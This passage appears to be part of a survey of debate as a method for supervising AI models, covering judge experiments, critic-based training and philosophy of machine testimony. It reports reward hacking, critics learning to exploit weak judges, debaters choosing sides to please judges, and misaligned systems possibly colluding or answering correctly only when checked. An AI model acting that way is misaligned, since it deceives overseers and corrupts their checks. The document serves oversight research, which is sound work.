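The numbers in Carro's experiment are small, and only four people abandoned a right answer after the debate. But Rahman's experiment shows the same pattern in nearly 900 sessions with different debaters and questions, though these sessions were not all independent because each participant judged several claims.

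### False background beliefs and related questions

Erroneous judges gained the most in Carro's main debate condition. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of grounded judges rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. However, erroneous judges had more room to improve because they started lower, and neither change was significant on its own. Erroneous judges never exceeded 48% accuracy in any condition, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because their false general belief still led them towards the wrong specific answer.

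Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helps with a related one. For instance, after the debate on the supposed supersonic ban, they could ask whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed would have good reason to choose the commercial flight.

Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, mainly because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debate condition. But the difference between those two figures could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The p-value for 58.4% against chance is 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so there is no statistical evidence of transfer. The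 experiment doesn't rule out transfer either, because 89 people are too few to detect a modest effect. The two questions also differed, and one may have been easier.

### Voting and talking it over

Theorists have suggested using juries to protect against the errors of a single judge. In Carro's study, the highest human accuracy came from groups of three judges. Their majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 45.8% and 65.3% when the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Both gains were significant.

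Carro and colleagues assembled the 72 groups afterwards from 216 people who had judged the same debates in the conditions already described, so no group actually voted. The votes therefore recount the same answers and don't separately confirm that debate works. Weighting increased the number of groups with the right answer at the end from 45 to 47.

Much of the extra gain is a mathematical effect of majority voting. If three independent judges are each right 45.3% of the time, their majority is right about 43% of the time. If each is right 58.4% of the time, their majority is right about 62.5% of the time. So the 13-point gain that these 216 people achieved as individuals becomes a 19-point gain among groups.

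The final score still suggests that a supervisor who has three judges should count their votes. But when most judges in a group had started with the false general belief, the group's vote was right only 41.7% of the time, even after the debate.

Discussion was less useful. In one condition, two to four people talked in an online chat for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. In another condition, each person exchanged messages with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose by 5.

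### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight AI models. The table gives the models' accuracy when the researchers asked them for their own opinions without assigning them a belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
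| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate may help human supervisors but not weaker AI ones, so they warn against fully automated supervision.

All five of the larger models, however, were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, probably because they had learned the relevant facts in training. They had much less to gain from the debate, and a debater arguing for the wrong answer could talk them out of something they knew. The comparison shows how debate affects judges with different amounts of knowledge, so it can't show how people and machines would compare if they were equally ignorant.

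To create some ignorance among the AI judges, the researchers told them to hold either the true or the false general belief. The results again depended on the model. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given, and its accuracy with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept answering from the false belief may have been following the first instruction, so its answers don't necessarily show that the argument failed to convince it.

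The small models had a simpler weakness, which was sensitivity to the order of the arguments. Gemma chose the right answer 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27.3% when it came second. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so this preference didn't favour either side overall, but Gemma's choices depended more on the order of the arguments than on their content.

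Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in the minority often gave way whether or not they were right. But panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds helped.

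### What people do well as judges, and where they fail

Human judges benefit from hearing an opponent. Their final accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in Michael's experiment with human debaters, in Khan's and in Rahman's, and about 9 points higher in Carro's. GPT-4's weak debates in 2023 are the exception. The studies used different subjects and debaters, and their judges ranged from trained annotators to people paid a few pounds to judge one debate, so the similarity of the figures may be partly luck. The gains still suggest that an opponent helps somewhat even without a hidden text. The hidden text, verified quotations and judges' training may explain why accuracy reached 88% in one experiment and stayed below 60% in another.

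People also have some idea of when they are right. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on about two thirds of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. A supervisor could accept these confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. In Carro's experiment, verdicts that met the same confidence threshold were right only 74% of the time.

Judges can be overconfident. In Michael's debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. In Carro's experiment, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, while their accuracy fell slightly.

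Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen debates between people in which the judge chose wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening speeches. Requiring a second round would prevent this error. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and a more attentive judge could not have made up for that. Khan and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations, were the most common cause of error in their debates.

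Better debaters might therefore make human judges more accurate, but they might also find new ways to mislead them. None of these experiments trained a debater against human judges over thousands of debates, as a developer using debate for supervision might. Khan's team came closest by selecting the most persuasive of 16 speeches, but an AI model made the selection. Carro's debaters had to defend whichever statement the researchers gave them, whereas a system trying to deceive its supervisor could look for the false claims people are most likely to believe.

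## Experiments in which AI models judge the debates

Training a debater takes many more verdicts than people can supply. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each debate, judging 100,000 practice debates would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. An AI judge is much faster and cheaper. In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and their team at Google DeepMind write that a system's attempt at one long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. No person could read that much quickly enough to guide training.

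The team expects developers to use current AI models to judge the training of the next ones. People would then write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual answers. In experiments, the judge is usually weaker than the debaters so that it can also represent a person supervising a more capable system. A weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a person because models from the same company have learned from similar data and may share mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

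### Biases of AI judges

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. But the order of the answers affected the judges' verdicts, and the judges favoured longer answers and their own output.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of speaking second. Four models debated each other in pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, picked the winners. In one format, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying and always had the last word. Each pair held 290 such debates, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far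 more often than chance could explain.

This may reflect a bias in the judge, but the second speaker also had the advantage of answering the first speech. Showing a judge the same speeches in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study, is a better test for bias.

Length had a large effect on the judge's decisions in preliminary training runs at Google DeepMind. When the researchers set no word limit for a model that criticised solutions to mathematics problems, its critiques grew much longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem.

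A judge's preference for its own output matters less when both debaters are copies of the same model, because it favors neither. It could still distort a comparison between debate and consultancy. A judge that favors the style of its own model family might accept a consultant's arguments too readily if the consultant is from that family, whereas in a debate an opponent from the same family would cancel the effect. Some of debate's apparent benefit could then come from correcting a bias that a judge from another company might not have.

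AI judges can also lean towards one side of a question before the debate begins. In the 2025 study, Haiku's verdicts on a given question favoured the same side 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. One side may also have been easier to defend.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak AI judges on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic, a wider range than the stories used in earlier experiments. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but when nothing was hidden from them, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering directly.

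The second comparison matters more to a supervisor, who can always ignore the debaters and try to answer alone. Debate also beats consultancy more easily when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half of the time, as in the original format. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tried "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chose which answer to defend.

### A proposer and a critic

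In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal let both debaters choose their positions. In their *proposer-critic debate*, one model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the solution, so the debaters have no hidden text to reveal.

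The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. A program could check every solution, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong.

They did not score judges by simple accuracy, because a judge can get a high score by accepting everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time but never catches an error. They used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. For each kind of solution,

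$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of solutions of that kind that the judge identified, $FP$ is the number it wrongly put in that group and $FN$ is the number it missed. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.82 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The table lists the five pairings of debater and judge. The middle columns give the share of problems each model solves alone, and the last column shows how many points higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

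| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
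| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two, but the size of the gain is less certain. When the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, it did better with consultancy and about the same with debate, which halved the gain. They consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate for that pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler instructions, so the gains of 14 and 16 points there might shrink too.

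Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. In training, accepting a wrong solution is the more harmful error because the reward teaches the model to produce more solutions like it, while a model that gets no reward for a correct solution only misses a chance to learn.

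The critic could have achieved this by objecting to everything, but then the judges would probably have rejected more correct solutions. When critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a bad solution rather than invented a flaw in a good one.

### When a critic helps

Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with zero as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it meets a bigger one. A critic objects that the program wrongly returns 0 for the list −5, −2. One judge traces the program on that list and confirms the error. Another accepts the program, writing that the critic has raised concerns about negative numbers but that the proposer's explanation is more thorough.

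Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only when two conditions are met. The first is that the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. To test this, they compared how well the critic decided whether to agree or disagree with a solution and how well the judge assessed it after seeing only the problem and the solution. The critic was better in all three pairings that benefited from debate. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the weaker Qwen pairing.

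A critic's usefulness depends on whether it has knowledge that the judge lacks. The debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them, since models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly assess 76% to 91% of the solutions. But this was true in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed, so the relative ease of checking doesn't explain why critics help.

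The second condition is that the judge treats the critic's speeches as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize". To measure this, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three pairings that benefited, judges did this in 91% to 100% of the reviewed debate verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82% of consultancies but 31% of debates. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates, and from 61% to 25% when it saw only the opening statements.

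A critic can make a weak judge less careful. When the judge is given two conflicting speeches, it can report what each side said and pick one, which takes less work than examining the solution, as it has to do when there is no critic.

The evidence for the first condition, a better critic, is stronger than for the second, a judge that checks. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment never paired a better critic with a judge that didn't check. Such a judge might still benefit from taking the critic's word, provided that the critic was usually right. In the pairings that benefited, the accuracy of judges who heard the critic was within three points of the critic's own. Either careful checking or following the critic's advice could explain this result.

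A judge that follows a better critic gets good results only while the critic is trying to be right. Checking the critic's objections gives the judge some protection against false ones. All the critics in this experiment were ordinary models with no training to mislead.

Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They identified the conditions from the same data the conditions explain, so the conditions still need to be tested on new pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports gains in mathematics too and describes the requirement as a capability threshold above which debate helps the judge. The programming results fit this description, since only the strongest of the three judges benefited. The puzzle results are harder to compare because the tasks are so different. Gemini 3 Flash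 solved only one puzzle in eight but could still make use of a critic.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap to debate, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge more text. Someone who needs a verdict on one solution may only need to ask a strong model to criticise it once. However, short solutions leave little room for the long arguments with a hidden flaw that worry theorists, and further rounds might matter more for those arguments.

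### Arguing for what the model already favours

In most earlier experiments, researchers told each debater which answer to defend. A model assigned the wrong answer was not necessarily lying, because it might have considered that answer correct. Carro and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters if a model argues for a position it already favours.

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Showing that a model answers consistently is weaker than showing that it believes something the way a person does, and the researchers call their measure relatively weak.

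Before some debates, the researchers described to a model a judge whose character suggested the opposite view to its own, then asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, if the model thought people should do their duty rather than take revenge, the researchers might describe a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely departed from their original view without a description of the judge. Debaters who can choose their own side may therefore defend what they expect the judge to accept rather than what they consider true.

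The actual judge, Haiku, was not told to play a character. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held, both in debates and in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation is that Haiku, the judge, shared the debaters' views, since language models learn from similar text and may agree on many moral questions. A model arguing for its own view would then usually also be arguing for Haiku's. The researchers did not measure Haiku's views, but it tended to choose the same side whoever was debating, which makes this explanation plausible.

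The judge's prior views could also explain an apparent contradiction in the results. The researchers asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments without telling it who had written them or what the writer's own view was. It rated arguments *against* the writer's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. A debater with the harder side may have to argue better and still lose, because the judge agreed with the other side from the start. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that deception may produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds.

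### Settling the disagreement without a contest

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the debaters should compete. In their method, two models that have given different answers try to find the correct one together. In each round, they identify the *crux*, the premise or step that causes the disagreement, and each model then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

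Suppose two models disagree about how long a chemical reaction takes because one assumes 20°C and the other 80°C. In a debate, each would defend its own result. The collaborative method has them check which temperature the question states, and the model that misread it can change its answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from sets that included graduate-level science. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first, so a judge that picked randomly between the two answers would be right half the time. The table shows the judges' average accuracy for each pair of models.

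| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always believing the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and the difference was statistically significant in 8. Debate did no better than a random choice between the two answers. Collaboration's advantage over simpler methods depended on the models. For GPT-4o and Claude, giving the judge two separate explanations worked better than either collaboration or debate. Always believing the stronger model would have been slightly more accurate overall than collaboration, although a supervisor might not know which model was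 stronger on a new subject.

The judge also had little influence on the result. Jiang and colleagues show that its accuracy is approximately

$$P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{still disagree}) \times q$$

where the first term is the probability that the models agree on the right answer and $q$ is the judge's chance of choosing correctly when they still disagree. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, so even a perfect judge could add only a few percentage points by settling the remaining disputes. When the models agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

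This is useful if the models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. A weak judge may do well to accept a conclusion that two stronger models reached by correcting each other. But it is then relying on their testimony, and it cannot detect when both have agreed on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could follow the arguments and had less need for an agreed answer.

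Debate and collaboration may therefore suit different problems. Two honest models with different information gain little by hiding their doubts from each other. If one model may be dishonest, asking the two to agree removes the other's incentive to expose its errors.

### Training models to debate

The experiments described so far in this section used models as their developers had released them, but the 2018 proposal was to train systems through debate.

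Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about written stories. The training did not use the correct answers, but the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged the trained debaters. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be more convincing brought no such improvement.

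In 2026 Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train AI debaters on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the proposer solved more problems correctly as training went on, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge. The problems were easy for the model at the start, which left little for debate to improve. The DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much the model could reason.

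Kenton and his colleagues at DeepMind used harder mathematics problems, which left the model room to improve. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They did not train the judge. In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge decided.

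The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If it accepted the solution in six of them, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training updated the same underlying model in both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but, in all but one version, used them only to measure progress. The exception was a third version, which rewarded correct answers directly and served as an approximate upper limit.

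Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the solutions began to get worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means the model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table gives each version's highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

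| Source of reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The researchers describe the improvement as recovering 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the known answers:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

In absolute terms, this is a gain of about 2 percentage points. It is based on three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with known answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that their calculation overstates the certainty because it treats related attempts at the same problem as independent.

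The researchers consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. On a task with no known answers, a developer can't see when a model starts to get worse, so they don't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its best result is safer there than one that reaches a similar peak and declines. However, the debate version learned more slowly, because the researchers reduced the size of each update and used only half of the training examples to improve solutions. Slower learning may have delayed some of the reward hacking, but it can't be the whole explanation if unrestricted critics still made accuracy collapse.

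#### What the critic learned

The word limit was essential because without it, the critic quickly came to dominate the game. The researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of training with debate. But a limit of 150 words also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

The critic did not become honest, either. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but it gradually stopped because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team accept this. They would release only the model's first response, without the debate, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as its attacks force the proposer to write correct solutions. No one should then believe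 a claim just because the critic makes it, and the judge has to be able to reject false objections.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, it did much better if the proposer could answer the critique. With this extra turn, accuracy was almost the same as with the normal judge and one critique. The extra turn made no difference for the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique was enough for capable judges.

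A separate test showed that a critic may be able to identify the correct verdict but still fail to convince the judge of it. When the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

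It is less clear how much the critic needs to be trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites work by Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of several speeches to approximate training with less compute. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In DeepMind's own preliminary runs, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. The two experiments used different methods and tasks, so either result may hold only in its own setting.

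#### Deliberately wrong answers

The DeepMind researchers also told the proposer to give wrong final answers. It did so at first, but training soon rewarded it for ignoring the instruction, and it became about as accurate as a proposer that hadn't been given it. The proposer recovered even without a critic, so debate wasn't necessary for this, though it again helped to prevent reward hacking later.

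The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction to be wrong when correct answers earn more reward. A model that had learned a lasting tendency to deceive might behave differently, for instance by answering correctly whenever it expected somebody to check. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues also warn that two already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge. Their method is meant to prevent a tendency to deceive from developing, and offers much less protection once it exists.

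The DeepMind experiments have so far covered only mathematics problems with a single correct answer. The team studies debate because developers also need to train models on work such as open-ended research, where no answer key exists and a persuasive mistake may be much harder to recognise. The team presents its results as an early step, and none of the training studies described here reports using debate to train a model for release.

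## Whether a machine can give testimony

An AI debater can argue whichever side it is assigned and then argue the opposite, as Nvidia's Megatron did at the Oxford Union. For example, a town might be deciding whether to close its high street to cars. In the morning, an AI debater argues for closure and reports that shops in a neighbouring town took 8% more money after a similar change. In the afternoon, it argues equally well to a different audience that the street should stay open, because 12 of the neighbouring town's 90 shops went out of business within two years. Both statistics may be true, but the conclusions contradict each other. Philosophers disagree about whether either audience has received testimony, and about what the listeners are justified in believing because the machine said it.

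Much of the philosophical argument about machine testimony concerns assertion. Some philosophers treat testimony and assertion as the same thing and others treat testimony as one kind of assertion, but *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) notes that all agree that whatever can testify can also assert. An argument that machines cannot assert is therefore also an argument that they cannot testify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the surface properties by which people recognise an assertion, such as the indicative mood, from the deeper properties that make it one. An AI debater's sentences have the surface properties, so the dispute is about the deeper ones.

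### A reliable source or a personal assurance

On one account, a person's word is simply evidence. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares testimony to an instrument reading. Both regularly indicate the truth, and people can learn from a reliable source without working out why it is reliable. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so nobody would gain knowledge from testimony if that required testimony to be generally reliable. A defender of Sosa can answer that it only requires the speaker to be reliable on the subject in question. For example, a dentist can be reliable about teeth even if people in general are often wrong.

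This account treats the debater's conclusion and its statistics differently. A listener who hears a statement should adjust her odds that it is true like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{speaker says it} \mid \text{it is true})}{P(\text{speaker says it} \mid \text{it is false})}$$

When assigned to argue for closure, the debater is equally likely to do so whether or not closure is a good idea, so the fact that it did should not by itself change anyone's opinion. Its report that shop takings rose can be evidence, however. If the machine would report a rise nine times in ten when there had been one, and twice in ten when there had not, the report is 4.5 times as likely if takings rose as if they didn't. A listener who started with even odds should now be about 82% confident that they rose. To work this out, she needs some idea of the machine's error rates, which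 most audiences don't have.

On the other account, a speaker also gives the listener an assurance. In an example from Freiman and Miller, Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and she says that it is. Penny has taken responsibility for the claim, so Sam can reproach her if he finds the clinic closed. When he reads 38.2°C on his daughter's thermometer, nobody has assured him that this reading is correct, though the manufacturer may vouch for the product in general. If testimony requires an assurance, what the AI debater says about the shops is testimony only if somebody is responsible for it.

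### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine cannot give testimony. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that making a claim commits the speaker to other things. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper must accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. She must also give reasons if challenged, and act as if the claim is true. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't think to leave. The child hasn't really made the claim, because she doesn't understand what the words commit her to.

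If claims are commitments of this kind, only a speaker whom others can hold responsible can make one. Sparrow and Flenady think that only something that could feel remorse and suffer punishment can be held responsible. They add that a machine has no expressive face or body to help anyone tell real remorse from pretence. Their argument also works for anyone who accepts for other reasons that machines are not morally responsible for what they do. The linguist Schlangen (2025) made a related point in a keynote lecture, arguing that something isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences.

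Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's statement is evidence only if a person vouches for it. But it may be unfair to hold a person responsible for a statement she had no means of checking, as will often happen with a complex AI system. They call this the *testimony gap*, after the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm that no person could foresee or control. They think people rarely notice the testimony gap because a manufacturer, a regulator or somebody else has usually vouched for a machine before the public relies on it.

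Yet people learn from things that nobody can hold responsible. Brandom himself discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red objects, and accepts that a person who hears it can infer that something red is there. Sparrow and Flenady reply that the listener is reasoning from the fact that the parrot squawked, as she might from a photocell's signal, and that she alone is responsible for the inference. They also accept that a person with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after observing it for long enough, even if she can't fully explain how it works.

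This is a good reply, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine's output is worthless unless someone vouches for it. A person who vouches for a machine because of its record must have treated its earlier outputs as evidence before anyone had vouched for them. Without her, an audience still has some evidence, but it has nobody to answer for mistakes.

Language models also do more than parrots. They can say that a red thing is coloured and cannot be green all over. Sparrow and Flenady respond that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to. The first point applies only to systems that can't act, and driverless cars do stop at red lights. So the argument depends on the claim that no machine can be held responsible.

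In the morning's high street debate, the machine can defend the 8% figure against a challenge, which looks like honouring a commitment. In the afternoon it defends the opposite conclusion, and nobody can hold it to what it said earlier. According to Sparrow and Flenady, it asserts nothing in either speech. But if its operator has checked the figures and stands behind them, the audience has the operator's testimony about the shops.

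### Speaking for the listener's sake

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reaches the same conclusion using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Cooperative speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear because they take account of what the other person wants to find out, an attitude Almotahari calls *discursive respect*. He argues that when an assertion works as it should, it passes on knowledge through such cooperation, so a speaker that cannot cooperate in this sense cannot assert.

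Almotahari argues that respect in a joint activity calls for respect in return, so if a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, she would have to return it. Someone who walks away while another person is in the middle of a sentence owes that person an apology or an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for its user. Contempt can make a person feel small, and he suggests that current models lack any comparable vulnerability.

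But perhaps the user owes the chatbot nothing only because it can't be hurt, even though it is thoroughly disposed to help her find the right answer. Almotahari replies that discursive respect, by its nature, gives the speaker a claim to the same treatment, so a disposition without that effect is too unlike respect to play the same role. This protects his account of assertion, but it matters less to somebody who wants to know whether shop takings rose. She needs the system to be disposed to get the figure right, whether or not she owes it respect.

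Almotahari accepts that reliable output could pass on knowledge without respect, and he compares this to the signals of macaques. He denies only that people inform each other this way when they give their word.

Liars seem to be a problem for Almotahari's account, because they assert things without any respect for the listener. He answers that liars can speak cooperatively and exploit this ability by pretending to do so. The answer also covers a person who argues an assigned side in a debate. She wants to win, but she too can speak cooperatively, and she can assert the statistics she cites. On Almotahari's view, a language model lacks this ability, so it asserts neither its conclusion nor its statistics, even if all of them are correct.

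Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion using the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A chatbot adapts to what the user types, but it doesn't reflect on the norms it follows and change its behavior as a result. The AI debater changes sides because its instructions have changed. A human debater may also switch sides when instructed, but she can change her mind about the topic too.

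### What a machine would need in order to assert

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for anything that asserts. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to represent how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

Language models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Developers often train models further so that their answers are correct or stay grounded in sources, and Butlin and Viebahn think that such models may meet it. But these models fail the second requirement, so neither kind of model can currently assert, though the paper does indicate what would have to change.

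The requirement concerns penalties from the agents with which the system interacts, so developers don't meet it by giving wrong answers less reward in training. A listener who catches the debater inventing a statistic has no way to penalise it. She can complain to the company, which may retrain the model, but the company then suffers the embarrassment and the expense. Retraining looks more like repairing a faulty product than reprimanding a speaker. Someone who considers it a reprimand would have to explain why recalibrating a thermometer isn't one too.

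The requirement of a descriptive function suggests that a debater's training matters. If a developer trains a model to be accurate and an organiser then tells it to argue for closure, its sentence about the shops may still have the function of describing them. A model that learns only from a judge's verdicts, like the critic in Google DeepMind's experiments, produces sentences whose function is to win. Such training could make a system better at debating while taking it further from assertion.

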